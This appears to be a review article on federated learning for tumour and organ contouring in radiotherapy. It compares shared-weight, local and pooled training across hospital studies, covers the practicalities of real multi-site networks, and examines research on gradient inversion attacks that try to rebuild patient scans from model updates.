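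### Brain metastases in Erlangen, Zurich and Stanford

Brain metastases are tumours that have spread to the brain from a cancer elsewhere. A patient may have several, many of them tiny, so a model has to find them before it can outline them. Huang and colleagues therefore scored detection separately in their 2024 study. Sensitivity is the share of real metastases that the model finds, and precision is the share of its marks that are real. The F score combines the two:

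$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{\text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\beta^2 \times \text{precision} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

F1 counts sensitivity and precision equally, while F2 gives sensitivity more weight. The team prefers F2 for clinical use, because a doctor can delete a false mark but may overlook a metastasis that the model missed. They counted a metastasis as found if the model's mark overlapped it by even one voxel, and scored outlines only for the metastases found.

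The study used six datasets, from Erlangen, Zurich, Stanford, the University of California San Francisco (UCSF), New York University and the BraTS challenge. In the main experiment, the Erlangen team trained a model on 600 scans and passed it to Zurich, which trained it further on 157 scans. Zurich did this both with and without the learning-without-forgetting penalty for departing from the incoming model's output. The researchers repeated the experiment with 56 public training scans from Stanford, which also allowed them to train on pooled scans.

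The scores below are averages over five runs on test patients from both hospitals in each pair. Surface Dice uses a tolerance of 1 mm.

| Training | Sensitivity | Precision | False metastases per patient | F1 | F2 | Surface Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich alone | 0.839 | 0.584 | 1.81 | 0.688 | 0.771 | 0.755 |
| Erlangen, then plain training in Zurich | 0.905 | 0.418 | 3.89 | 0.570 | 0.732 | 0.821 |
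| Erlangen, then Zurich with the penalty | 0.864 | 0.815 | 0.59 | 0.839 | 0.854 | 0.737 |
| Stanford alone | 0.686 | 0.591 | 3.29 | 0.630 | 0.661 | 0.592 |
| Erlangen, then plain training on Stanford scans | 0.854 | 0.455 | 6.66 | 0.593 | 0.726 | 0.823 |
| Erlangen, then Stanford scans with the penalty | 0.763 | 0.811 | 1.16 | 0.786 | 0.772 | 0.779 |
| The same, cycling four times | 0.796 | 0.708 | 2.15 | 0.749 | 0.776 | 0.798 |
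| Erlangen and Stanford scans pooled | 0.783 | 0.832 | 1.03 | 0.807 | 0.792 | 0.827 |

#### Why plain training in Zurich produced false metastases

Most metastases in the other datasets lie inside the brain tissue, but Zurich's scans also include tumours that grow from the membranes around the brain, close to its surface. A network trained on those scans learned to mark suspicious spots near the surface, but it also marked spots outside the brain. On Zurich's own test patients, the Zurich-only model made about six false marks per patient. Deleting everything outside the brain cut this to one.

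The Erlangen model didn't make this error when it arrived in Zurich, but after plain further training it did, even on Erlangen's patients. It found 91.5% of the metastases in Erlangen, but only 36.2% of its marks were real metastases, compared with 90% for the original Erlangen model. The F1 score of 0.570 in the table excludes marks outside the brain. Including them lowers it to 0.506.

With the penalty, the model made no false marks outside the brain and kept most of its precision in Erlangen. Plain training caused a different problem with Stanford's scans, which contain about 12 metastases each, compared with about two in Erlangen. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to expect too many. Some of its "false" metastases may be real, because the team found a tiny one in Stanford's data that the original annotators had missed.

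#### What the penalty did and didn't improve

The penalty gave the best detection scores of the three methods tested for Zurich, but its advantage over Zurich's own model was 0.151 on F1 and only 0.083 on F2, the measure the team recommends. Its outlines were worse, with a surface Dice of 0.737, compared with 0.755 for Zurich's own model and 0.821 for plain further training. Plain further training also found more metastases than the penalty did, so the penalty's lower surface Dice doesn't come from counting harder tumours.

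The combined results also lack an important comparison with the original Erlangen model before any further training. Huang and colleagues describe that model's sensitivity and precision in Zurich as decent, so part of the benefit may have come from handing over a good model. The shared model's published sensitivity and precision imply an F1 score of about 0.86 in Erlangen and 0.77 in Zurich. Each hospital's own model scored slightly higher on its own patients, at 0.876 and 0.802, after the team deleted marks outside the brain. Sharing therefore produced one model that worked at both hospitals, but it did not improve detection at either.

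For Stanford, the penalty brought the shared model's F2 score to 0.772, close to the 0.792 of the model trained on pooled scans. Sending the model around four times raised F2 only to 0.776 and nearly doubled the number of false metastases. Surface Dice rose from 0.779 to 0.798, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

Huang and colleagues call the method privacy-preserving in the title and throughout the article, meaning that no scans left the hospitals. They didn't test whether Zurich could recover anything about Erlangen's patients from the weights it received.

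### Is pooled training the right target?

Researchers often judge weight sharing by how closely it matches pooled training. That makes sense only if pooling helps, and the brain metastasis data show that it doesn't always. Huang and colleagues also trained one model on pooled scans from five datasets. Privacy rules kept Zurich's scans out of the pool, but the team tested the model on Zurich's patients too.

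| Test patients | F1, own model | F1, pooled model | Surface Dice, own model | Surface Dice, pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erlangen | 0.876 | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.880 |
| Stanford | 0.688 | 0.807 | 0.671 | 0.839 |
| UCSF | 0.769 | 0.772 | 0.759 | 0.839 |
| New York | 0.625 | 0.702 | 0.600 | 0.767 |
| BraTS | 0.658 | 0.587 | 0.595 | 0.689 |
| Zurich (not in the pool) | 0.802 | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.775 |

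Pooling improved the outlines everywhere, but it clearly improved detection only at Stanford and New York. For the BraTS patients, false detections rose from about two to nearly five per patient. Many scans in the BraTS and New York collections are coarse in one direction, which makes small tumours hard for both people and software to see, and adding scans from other hospitals can't restore the missing detail.

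In breast MRI simulations by Skorupko and colleagues, the smallest of the four collections, with 64 scans, gained the most from sharing weights. With the same network design for all, its Dice score rose by 0.109 over training on its own scans alone. The largest, with 980 scans, gained 0.003, and the other two gained 0.032 and 0.037. Pooled training scored only 0.004 to 0.015 higher than weight sharing. A hospital with many scans may therefore gain little itself but still help its partners a great deal.

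Weight sharing sometimes improved overlap without reducing stray marks. In the Duke collection, sharing one network design raised the Dice score, which measures overlap, from 0.616 to 0.653. But HD95, a measure of boundary error that stray marks can increase, rose from 34 to 40 mm. Training on pooled scans gave an HD95 of 59 mm. HD95 fell to 29 mm when Duke kept a network suited to its own finer images.

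Heart MRI from five hospitals was more uniform, and the gains were smaller, between 0.002 and 0.020. The exception was Hamburg, where HD95 halved from 6.6 to 3.3 mm. On patients from Dijon, who were not in the training data, the Dice score was 0.887 for local models, 0.897 for the shared model and 0.898 for the pooled one.

Results for brain tumours are similar. Manthe, Duffner and Lartizien (2024) found in *Federated brain tumor segmentation* that federated averaging scored within about 0.01 of pooled training.

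### Hospitals that lose out

An average over all patients can hide a hospital where the shared model works badly. *Whole-brain radiomics for clustered federated personalization in brain tumor segmentation* (2023) gives separate results for each hospital in a simulated federation. At the hospital with the most test patients, 77, federated averaging scored 0.926 and pooled training 0.930. At another, with six test patients, federated averaging scored 0.491 and pooled training 0.625. Because the second hospital had so few patients, this gap lowers the overall average by less than 0.005.

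Federated averaging favours large hospitals partly by design. Suppose one hospital has 100 scans, another has 10, and both train for one epoch per round. The larger hospital takes ten times as many training steps, and its weights count ten times as much in the average. Manthe and colleagues point out that this gives large hospitals a double advantage. They found that federated averaging worked well for large and typical hospitals but penalised those with unusual data.

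A hospital can recover some of the loss by training the final shared model a little further on its own scans. At the hospital with six test patients, this raised the Dice score from 0.491 to 0.609. But the resulting model is fitted to that hospital and may work less well elsewhere, as the plain further training in Zurich shows.

Hospitals can also keep part of the network private throughout training. Fu, Zhang and colleagues divided abdominal MRI scans from 20 patients unevenly among four simulated hospitals (*Personalized federated learning for abdominal multi‐organ segmentation based on frequency domain aggregation*, 2024). Plain federated averaging reached an average Dice score of only 0.495. The score rose to 0.619 when each hospital kept its own normalisation statistics and final layer, which turns the network's features into organ labels. A more elaborate way of averaging the remaining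 weights raised it to 0.639. The comparison is encouraging for hospitals with very different data, but the study used only 20 patients, and the scores are too low for clinical use.

Sharing can also hurt a hospital with better images. In the fetal ultrasound experiments of Skorupko and colleagues, Spain had the best images. On Spain's own patients, the local model scored 0.942, the shared design 0.938 and pooled training 0.932. The average distance error (HD95) worsened more sharply, from 30 pixels for the local model to 48 for the shared design and 56 for pooled training. The hospitals in Egypt and Malawi gained from sharing.

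Differences in how doctors draw outlines are harder to fix, because they change what counts as a correct answer. Skorupko and colleagues tested their breast models on scans from Gdańsk, where clinicians had drawn tumours as coarse regions. The models drew finer outlines and scored lower, at 0.582 whether they were trained by sharing weights or pooling scans. The low score partly reflects this difference in outlining style, which neither training method would resolve. The hospitals would need to agree on an outlining protocol first.

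### Lung tumours and the head and neck

Choudhury, Volmer and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Privacy-Preserving Health Care Analytics and Implementation of the Personal Health Train*, connected 12 hospitals in eight countries to outline lung tumours on CT. They used scans of 2,078 patients, 1,606 for training and 472 for testing. The network was large for a contouring project, although Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, had 71 sites for brain tumours.

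The hospitals trained in two groups, one of seven and one of six, with one hospital belonging to both. The first group completed 64 rounds and the second 26, and neither model improved noticeably after round 26. Choudhury and colleagues show the Dice scores only as curves over the rounds. They trained no single-hospital or pooled models for comparison, and assumed from earlier studies that federated training would match pooled training. They say the model needs further work before it is accurate enough for clinical use. The project shows that such a network can run across continents, but not whether the hospitals got better outlines by joining it.

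The 2025 congress programme of ESTRO, the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology, lists a talk on a later, larger project that used federated learning to outline lung tumours, with data from more than 3,500 patients at 20 institutions.

For the head and neck, the evidence comes from tasks related to contouring. Chen, Horowitz and Yuan (2025), in *Federated prediction for scalable and privacy-preserved knowledge-based planning in radiotherapy*, trained a network to predict how the radiation dose should be distributed, using 340 treatment plans. They divided 240 among eight simulated hospitals for training and validation. Federated averaging beat training at single hospitals and came close to pooled training. However, Chen and colleagues divided a single dataset at random and varied only the number of plans at each hospital. They didn't test the differences in scanners, patients and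 outlining habits that caused most of the problems in the other studies.

### What small gains mean in the clinic

Ding and colleagues report a range of average Dice gains, with 0.005 in the middle. What a gain of that size means in practice depends on how it is spread across outlines. If every outline improved slightly, no doctor would notice. For a cube-shaped organ 50 voxels wide, the gain would amount to correcting each face by about a twelfth of a voxel, which is far smaller than the disagreements between oncologists at the Utrecht workshop.

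The same gain could also come from preventing a few serious errors. Nine organs on 60 test scans give up to 540 Dice scores. If a model outlined well three organs it had previously missed, the average would rise by about 0.005. The three missed left kidneys in Heidelberg could therefore cancel a small improvement in every other outline, and neither change would be visible in the average.

For this reason, counts of failures are a better guide to the value of weight sharing than the average Dice score. In the strongest results, models trained with weight sharing produced two false kidneys instead of ten, and about one false metastasis for every two patients instead of nearly four per patient. Each avoided failure saves a correction and removes an error that a tired doctor might overlook. However, these counts come from few patients, and the number of false kidneys was sharply lower only in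 comparison with the weaker of the two local models.

The benefit also depends on which structure the model outlines. Pang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multicentre evaluation of deep learning CT autosegmentation of the head and neck*, tested contouring software at seven institutions and measured overall time savings of 42% and 49% in two phases. But they found no significant saving for five groups of lymph nodes, and at some centres correcting the software's outlines took longer than drawing them by hand. A hospital could not predict from a better average score whether the software would save it time on a particular structure.

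Neither Ding and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues measured how long doctors took to correct the shared models' outlines, or how the remaining errors would change the radiation dose. Such evidence is scarce for contouring software in general, according to *A prospective multicenter trial of deep learning auto-segmentation for organs at risk* (2026). In that trial, 37 doctors outlined organs on scans of 500 patients from five centres, by hand and with AI assistance. A similar trial of a federated model would also need to include each hospital's own model, because the hospital would otherwise use that.

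## How often has this been done between real hospitals, and what does it take?

Most published federations in cancer imaging are simulations, run by researchers who already hold all the scans. In a real federation, each hospital keeps its own scans and trains on its own computer behind its own firewall.

In some simulations, researchers assign scans to pretend hospitals at random or in a pattern they choose. Other simulations, such as the BraTS experiments, group scans by the site they came from. This keeps real differences between hospitals that an artificial split may lose.

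In *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, Shi, Li and Cai (2026) counted how many studies took each approach. They searched for work on eleven types of cancer published between January 2019 and August 2026, and kept 68 studies out of 6,361 records.

| Characteristic | Studies | Share of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, artificial split | 34 | 50.0% |
| Simulated, split by site | 32 | 47.1% |
| Trained across a real network | 6 | 8.8% |
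| Tested on an outside institution or dataset | 12 | 17.6% |
| No privacy protection beyond keeping data local | 36 | 52.9% |
| Shared only part of the model or other intermediate information | 16 | 23.5% |
| Added noise (differential privacy) | 7 | 10.3% |
| Encrypted updates so that the server could combine them unread | 6 | 8.8% |

The counts for the three training settings add up to 72 because some studies belong to more than one category. Weight sharing helps most when a model has to work at another hospital, but only 12 studies tested a model on outside patients.

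The count of six real networks is too low. The review's list of brain tumour studies omits the 71-site project by Pati and colleagues, which is larger than any study on that list.

An earlier review, *Federated machine learning in healthcare* (Teo, Jin and colleagues, 2024), covered 612 articles from all areas of healthcare, published up to August 2023, and found that 5.2% of them, or about 32, applied federated learning in real life. The later figure of 8.8% doesn't show that real networks are becoming more common, because the two reviews cover different fields. The difference is also small, since 5.2% of the later review's 68 studies would be three or four instead of six.

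### Brain tumours at 71 sites

Pati and colleagues trained a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using MRI scans of 6,314 patients from 71 sites on six continents. Of these sites, 49 trained the model on their own computers and six only tested the result. Scans from the other 16 were already public, and the team added them as a single dataset.

The model outlined three overlapping regions: the enhancing tumour, which brightens with injected contrast; the tumour core, which surgeons try to remove; and the whole tumour, including the surrounding swelling, which matters for radiotherapy. The team compared this model with their starting model, which they had trained only on the public scans. The final scores below are estimates, based on reading the published percentages as relative gains.

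| Region | Starting Dice score | Gain on patients set aside by the sites | Estimated final score | Gain at the six outside sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing tumour | 0.63 | 27% | 0.80 | 15% |
| Tumour core | 0.62 | 33% | 0.82 | 27% |
| Whole tumour | 0.75 | 16% | 0.87 | 16% |

These gains are large partly because the starting model was trained on only 231 patients. A preliminary federated model trained on 2,471 patients, however, did about as well on outside patients as the final one, which was trained on more than twice as many. The team also had each of the four largest sites train the starting model further on its own scans, then averaged the four models' outputs. The averaged outputs were not significantly worse than the federated model's. Pati and colleagues note that the preliminary model already differed from the reference outlines by no more than experts differ from each other,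 so there was little room to improve.

The outlines from Site 48, which had 46 patients, contained serious errors. The model's scores there were unstable and stayed well below the average, but the team recognised the problem only after training had finished, when they looked for sites with unusually low scores. They found similar errors in a small sample of scans that the site shared, so checking the labels required moving some data. The shared model kept improving despite these errors, probably because the site was small, but nobody knows how much better it would have been without them.

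### Testing finished models at 32 sites

The same network later hosted the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, described in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025). The organisers tested 41 models on patients from 32 institutions. Despite the challenge's name, participants had trained these models on pooled scans, so the results show how well brain tumour models work at different hospitals but are not evidence about federated training.

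The best model's median Dice score was above 0.9 at most institutions, compared with about 0.83 between human experts. But most models did worse at institutions 10, 11, 16 and 30, especially on the tumour core and the enhancing tumour. The best model failed on some patients even at institutions that had supplied some of its training scans. In one case, it mistook bright areas caused by another disease for swelling around the tumour. In another, it missed a small patch of enhancing tumour separate from the main one.

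Some of the reference outlines were wrong too. After the competition, 16 institutions shared scans of 1,201 patients, and an organiser found major errors in the outlines for 125 of the patients (10.4%). Some outlines were empty, and in 43 cases the annotators had labelled blood as enhancing tumour. Excluding the faulty cases barely changed the results. An organiser couldn't have made this check if the scans had stayed in the hospitals.

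Even testing finished models took weeks to set up. Five institutions ran only some of the models because of technical problems, including incompatible graphics cards. Running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on one graphics card, but the organisers found that communication with the hospitals caused more delay than computing.

### What hospitals have to do before training

In *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer*, Tölle, Garthe and colleagues (2025) connected eight German university hospitals that together had 8,104 heart CT scans of patients who needed a new aortic valve. The model had to locate landmarks around the valve and outline calcium deposits.

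The first step was ethics approval, which committees in seven cities waived because the study used existing scans from routine care. Berlin's rules accept a waiver from another committee. Judging by their reference numbers, six of these decisions appear to date from 2021 and the seventh from 2024. The committees also didn't require patients' consent, on the grounds that the hospitals would not disclose any data to each other. That reasoning holds only if the weights reveal nothing about individual patients. In the 71-site study, by contrast, patients had given informed consent.

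The German hospitals all bought the same machine, but their local rules differed, so each needed its own installation and network settings. The hospitals' firewalls allowed only connections that started from inside, so each machine had to keep checking a server in Heidelberg for work. That server accepted requests only from approved addresses. The Utrecht and Heidelberg project got around a similar restriction by exchanging files through cloud storage.

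Getting scans out of the hospitals' own archives was difficult. Some archives couldn't export large numbers of scans automatically, so those hospitals couldn't use their full collections. Names for scan series varied even within one hospital, which made it hard to find the right scan for each patient. Some hospitals had to anonymise the scans completely, while others could replace names with codes.

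Few of the scans had labels. Landmarks for the valve and coronary arteries were marked on 251, landmarks for a thin wall inside the heart called the membranous septum on 116, and outlines of calcium on 118. The team first trained networks on these scans, then used the networks to label the rest. They also compared landmark positions across hospitals and found, without seeing the images, that the upper and lower points of the septum were swapped on some scans. This check works for landmarks because hearts have similar geometry, but it would be harder for tumours, which can appear almost anywhere.

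Tölle and colleagues needed many conference calls just to set up the hardware and software. Pati and colleagues also list the number of emails and calls among their main difficulties. Hospital security officers interviewed them, and security teams had access to the source code. In a survey after the project, 96% of the training sites called the written instructions for preparing data essential.

Most of this effort comes at the start. Foley and colleagues, who built the software for the 71-site network, write that later experiments can start quickly once every site has the software and a valid security certificate. The German hospitals plan to reuse their network, and more hospitals are joining it. The brain tumour group has since worked on outlining tumours after treatment, according to a press release from the Luxembourg Institute of Health, *Federated Learning* (2025). But the FeTS organisers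 warn that changes in staff, hardware or software at any site can make a network hard to maintain.

### Keeping a federation running

Hindawi, Szubstarski and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis*, connected three sites to outline the brain lesions that multiple sclerosis causes. The researchers worked for the drug company Roche, which supplied 149 scans from an earlier trial. An academic medical centre in Switzerland contributed 325 scans, and one in Germany contributed 38.

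Each site had to approve any program before it could run on local data. So that each hospital didn't have to review the code itself, the team set up a central review and let the sites download only approved versions. All three sites had to stay online during training, because an outage at one stopped the round for everyone. Slow computers also cause delays. Shi and colleagues cite a melanoma project whose experiments took several days because the images were large and the hospitals' computers differed in speed.

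The multiple sclerosis model scored 0.80 on Roche's test scans, 0.71 on the Swiss ones and 0.66 on the German ones. A model that Roche trained only on its own scans scored 0.88 on Roche's test scans, so the shared model was less accurate for Roche's own patients. The shared model found slightly more of the lesions (a sensitivity of 0.89 instead of 0.85), but its precision was 0.74 instead of 0.90.

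Hindawi and colleagues didn't train local models at the other two sites, so it is unknown whether those sites gained. They point out that training local models requires technical expertise hospitals may not have. They also didn't report how Roche's own model performed on the Swiss and German patients, where the shared model was most likely to do better. Privacy rules prevented them from training a pooled model for comparison.

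The heart CT results depended on the type of network. At hospitals outside the training group, federated training reduced a U-Net's average error for the valve and coronary landmarks from 4.27 to 3.75 mm, but lowered its Dice score for calcium from 0.644 to 0.391. A transformer, which is better at relating distant parts of an image, improved from 0.466 to 0.692 on calcium. Tölle and colleagues claim that federated training was superior for every task, but it made the U-Net worse on calcium.

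### What simulations leave out

Simulations usually use data that has already been prepared, which is the hardest part of the work. In the BraTS collection, experts have already aligned the scans, removed the skull from the images and outlined the tumours following a common protocol. The sites in Pati and colleagues' project had to do this themselves, with software and instructions from the organisers. Shi and colleagues add that even simulations that divide the data by site leave out differences in computing power, limited connections and the need to coordinate institutions.

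Simulations allow comparisons that are rarely possible in real networks. Because the researchers hold all the scans, they can train a model on the pooled scans and measure how much accuracy is lost by keeping them apart. They can also repeat an experiment many times or test several methods on the same data.

In the FeTS challenge, seven teams competed in a simulation, using scans from 23 sites, to find better ways of averaging weights and choosing which hospitals should train in each round. The winning team trained only at the six largest sites, and several others found that leaving some sites out of a round made training faster without reducing accuracy. In the previous year's competition, passing one model from site to site worked less well than averaging weights.

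The organisers also simulated the time each round would take, mostly from the number of scans at each site, so their results can't show which method would work best if a hospital's connection failed or its security team took months to approve the software.

### Use in radiotherapy clinics

The published projects don't show that doctors routinely use a federated model to plan radiotherapy. Pati and colleagues released models that they call clinically deployable, including a version that runs about four and a half times faster and needs no specialised hardware, but they don't report that any clinic has adopted them. The 12-hospital lung tumour model isn't yet accurate enough for clinical use. A company could have trained a commercial contouring product this way without publishing the details, so some clinics may be using a federated model without any published report of it.

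The wider evidence is also at an early stage. *From Challenges and Pitfalls to Recommendations and Opportunities* (2024), a review of healthcare studies up to May 2024, found it unclear which federated methods could be useful in clinics. More than two years later, Shi and colleagues still describe a substantial gap between research and clinical deployment. Most of the studies they reviewed used past patients' data, so those studies can't show whether a model stays accurate as hospitals replace scanners, treat different patients or leave the network. Before using a model in clinics, the partners would also need to agree who approves each new version and who responds when it fails.

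## Can a patient's scan be rebuilt from the updates a hospital sends?

A hospital that sends only model updates still discloses patient data if someone who receives them can reconstruct scans from them, which is called gradient inversion. Researchers have done this many times, but mostly with updates unlike those that hospitals send. It works best when an update comes from one image and one training step, or when the server has tampered with the model. When an update combines hundreds of steps on many scans, individual images are much harder to separate. Few researchers have tried gradient inversion on networks that outline organs, and even fewer have tried it in 3D.

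### Why an update can contain an image

The simplest case is a single artificial neuron connected to every pixel of an image. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and then adds one more trained number, called the bias. For an image of two pixels, its output is

$$z = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b$$

Let $e$ be the error signal, the rate at which the loss would rise if $z$ rose slightly. Raising $w_1$ a little changes $z$ by $x_1$ times as much, while raising $b$ changes $z$ by the same amount. The gradients are therefore

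$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = e\,x \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = e$$

Dividing the first by the second leaves $x$, the image. *UIFV* (2024), a study of attacks on organisations that hold different data about the same people, lists this division among the known ways to recover data directly.

Suppose the two pixels have values of 0.2 and 0.7 and the error signal is 0.5. The weight gradient is (0.10, 0.35) and the bias gradient is 0.5, so anyone who has both can calculate

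$$\frac{(0.10,\ 0.35)}{0.5} = (0.2,\ 0.7)$$

This requires no guessing. It also works if the hospital sends the weight change from one plain training step, because the learning rate multiplies both gradients and cancels out.

If the hospital adds a second image, (0.8, 0.1), with the same error signal, the weight gradient averaged over the two images is (0.25, 0.20) and the bias gradient is still 0.5. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (0.5, 0.4), the average of the two images. Many other pairs have the same average, such as (0.4, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.5), so nobody can tell from this neuron alone which pair the hospital used.

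A real network has many neurons, and each one mixes the images in different proportions, so an attacker gets many different averages instead of one. If a neuron responds to only one image in the batch, dividing its weight gradients by its bias gradient gives that image exactly.

A U-Net has no neuron connected to the whole scan. Its first layer slides a small block of weights, often 3 × 3 × 3, across the scan, and the gradient adds up the contributions from every position. The division would therefore give only a weighted average of all the 3 × 3 × 3 neighbourhoods in the scan, or 27 numbers, so an attacker has to search for an image instead.

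### Searching for an image that fits the update

The attacker starts with random noise or a generic image and calculates the update that a hospital would have sent if it had trained on that image. The attacker then compares this with the real update, adjusts the pixels to bring the two closer, and repeats the process thousands of times. In symbols, the search is for

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; D\big(g(x),\, g^{*}\big) + R(x)$$

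Here $g^{*}$ is the hospital's update, $g(x)$ is the update the candidate image $x$ would produce, and $D$ measures the difference between them. Many attacks compare only the directions of the two updates, not their sizes. The last term, $R(x)$, penalises images that look implausible, for example because neighbouring pixels differ too much. The attacker also needs the weights the hospital started from, which the server has because it sent them.

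The earliest attacks of this kind worked only on tiny images. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) reports that by 2020 the best method could rebuild a single high-resolution photograph, or low-resolution images from batches of up to 100.

Larger batches make the search harder because more combinations of images fit the same update, as in the two-pixel example. Extra training steps also make it harder, because after the first step the hospital calculates its gradients from weights that the server never sees. The attacker must either reproduce the whole sequence of steps or approximate the total change as the result of a single step.

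Batch normalisation can both help and hinder an attacker. During training, it rescales a network's features using their average and spread in the current batch. The running averages that it stores usually travel with the weights. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, show that a server can work backwards from the running averages to the exact values for the batch. With the usual setting, each new running average is nine parts old value and one part batch value, so

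$$\mu_{\text{batch}} = 10\,\mu_{\text{new}} - 9\,\mu_{\text{old}}$$

If each new batch has a weight of one tenth in a feature's running average, and that average rises from 2.00 to 2.05, the feature's average in the batch was (10 × 2.05) − (9 × 2.00) = 2.5. The attacker can use this figure as a target for the average features of the missing images. The calculation is exact only if the hospital took a single training step.

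The rescaling itself makes the search harder, because the gradient depends on the unknown images in a more complicated way. Many early experiments avoided this problem by fixing the normalisation values in advance, which is normal when a network is in use but not while it is training.

### One X-ray leaked, and the others did not

Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, tested the attack with normalisation values that changed during training. They simulated nine hospitals training a ResNet-18 network to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Eight hospitals had 8, 32, 128 or 512 training images each and used batches of four or eight. The ninth had a single X-ray. In every round, each hospital trained for one epoch before sending its update.

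To help the attack, the researchers started its search from an average of many chest X-rays in another public collection. Because all chest X-rays look somewhat alike, this average already resembled the target, which makes the results harder to interpret. The researchers measured likeness with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and local structure and equals 1 for identical images. The average image scored 0.37 against the ninth hospital's X-ray. An attacker could get that score without learning anything from the update, so only a higher score is evidence of a leak.

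They turned this into a measure of leakage:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{SSIM of the rebuilt image} - \text{SSIM of the generic image}}{\text{SSIM of the generic image}}$$

For example, a rebuilt image that scored 0.74 would have a leakage of 1, and one that scored 0.37 would have a leakage of 0.

Only the ninth hospital had positive leakage, and its rebuilt X-ray was recognisable. The other hospitals' rebuilt images were less like their real X-rays than the generic image was. The X-ray that leaked from the ninth hospital was also one of the first hospital's eight, so training on seven others as well was enough to hide it from this attack. Experiments on photographs of the retina gave similar results.

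Hatamizadeh and colleagues found that even an unrecognisable image could score about 0.5 on the index, so a positive score doesn't prove that anyone could identify the patient. Because the index describes the whole picture, a rebuilt image could also score poorly overall and still show a pacemaker or a missing lung.

They also tested adding random noise to the hospitals' updates. As the noise increased, the rebuilt X-ray looked more like the generic image the search had started from. In most rounds, the ninth hospital's X-ray still leaked until the noise was around 25 times the 95th percentile of the numbers in the update. More noise also made the shared model less accurate. Noise of this kind doesn't by itself provide a formal privacy guarantee.

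Updates from late in training gave sharper images than early ones. For the hospitals with more than one image, the late results began to look like real chest X-rays but matched none in the training data. Networks that had already been trained before the project leaked more than networks that started from random weights. This matters for radiotherapy because many projects start from a trained model, as Ding and colleagues did in Utrecht.

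Hatamizadeh and colleagues concluded that earlier work had probably exaggerated the danger. All of them worked at NVIDIA, which makes the federated learning software they used. They did not test segmentation networks or attacks that use image generators.

*In-depth Analysis of Privacy Threats in Federated Learning for Medical Data* (2024) reports more alarming results. It compares four attacks on medical images and counts an attack as successful only if the rebuilt image has an SSIM of at least 0.9. The strongest attack, GradInv, could rebuild high-quality images from ResNet-18. In the NVIDIA experiments, attacks on the same kind of network exposed only one hospital's X-rays.

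### Why the same network can leak or resist

Valadi and colleagues show that small changes to a model can determine whether the attack works. They compared two versions of ResNet-18 that differ only in whether normalisation comes before or after each layer's main calculation. Both trained on batches of 16 photographs, each 32 pixels wide. The attack rebuilt images with visible content when normalisation came first but failed when it came afterwards. The second version also became vulnerable when they held the normalisation values constant.

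They then tested five modern image classifiers on 224 × 224 pixel photographs, under conditions that favoured the attacker. Each update came from one image and one training step, the attacker knew the correct label, and they chose a target image that was easy to rebuild. Only Swin-T leaked anything recognisable, and then only coarse shapes and colours. When they added a second image to the batch, the result from Swin-T was also noise.

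Networks that find objects in photographs were at least as resistant. None of the three tested leaked a recognisable image in normal training, even with one image per batch. With fixed normalisation values, one of them leaked a faint but visible image.

A failed search might only mean that the attacker searched badly. To check this, the researchers blended the real image with noise in gradually changing proportions, from pure noise to the real image. At each point, they tested whether a step towards the real image improved the match more than ten random steps of the same size. For the three object detectors in normal training, a random step improved the match more in 88% to 97% of the comparisons. An attacker who started from noise would therefore have had almost nothing to guide the search towards the real image. The test was not informative for the larger photographs, because even the resistant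 networks passed it.

Valadi and colleagues conclude that rebuilding images is unlikely to succeed with modern classifiers and detectors. The first version of their paper dates from August 2025 and the latest from October 2026. Five of the seven authors work at Scaleout Systems, which sells federated learning software, so the company benefits if hospitals consider the method safe. But the experiments gave attackers more advantages than they would have in most real projects, and the researchers acknowledge weaknesses in their study. They used only one target image in each setting and judged success partly by eye. In the ResNet-18 comparison, the result they counted as a success scored 0.054 on SSIM, a measure of image similarity, and the failure scored 0.041.

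Their conclusion explicitly excludes medical imaging. They note that common medical setups, with small networks and low-resolution images, resemble the ones they found vulnerable. One of the classifiers that resisted reconstruction at 224 × 224 pixels leaked its training images completely after they adapted it to images 32 pixels wide. They also left out attackers who use a trained image generator and servers that break the training protocol. Other researchers report the best results under these conditions.

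### Using an image generator to fill in the scan

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic images by removing the noise in small steps. A model trained on public CT slices learns what CT slices usually look like. *GradInvDiff* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model to guide the search. At each step, the attacker adjusts the half-finished image so that the update it would produce moves closer to the hospital's. The diffusion model then keeps the result looking like a medical image.

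They assumed an honest-but-curious server and tested two classifiers, ResNet-18 and the smaller LeNet. They kept the target images out of the diffusion model's training data. The table gives SSIM scores for ResNet-18 when the update came from a single image.

| Images | Best search without a generator | Earlier diffusion attack | GradInvDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver CT slices, 64 × 64 pixels | 0.382 | 0.426 | 0.711 |
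| Chest X-rays, 224 × 224 pixels | 0.264 | 0.487 | 0.471 |
| Blood cells, 64 × 64 pixels | 0.479 | 0.539 | 0.578 |

The new attack did much better than the earlier one on CT slices. However, a full CT slice usually has 512 × 512 pixels, 64 times as many as these images. On chest X-rays, the new attack scored slightly lower than the earlier one on SSIM but much better on a measure designed to reflect how similar two images look to people.

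Wang and colleagues describe their attack as stable with larger batches. They tested this only on the blood cell images, where the ResNet-18 score fell from 0.578 for one image to 0.499 for a batch of four and 0.390 for a batch of eight. They don't report how similar those images are to one another, so it's unclear how much of the 0.390 came from the update. Any blood cell image would somewhat resemble the target, just as the average chest X-ray scored 0.37 in the NVIDIA experiments.

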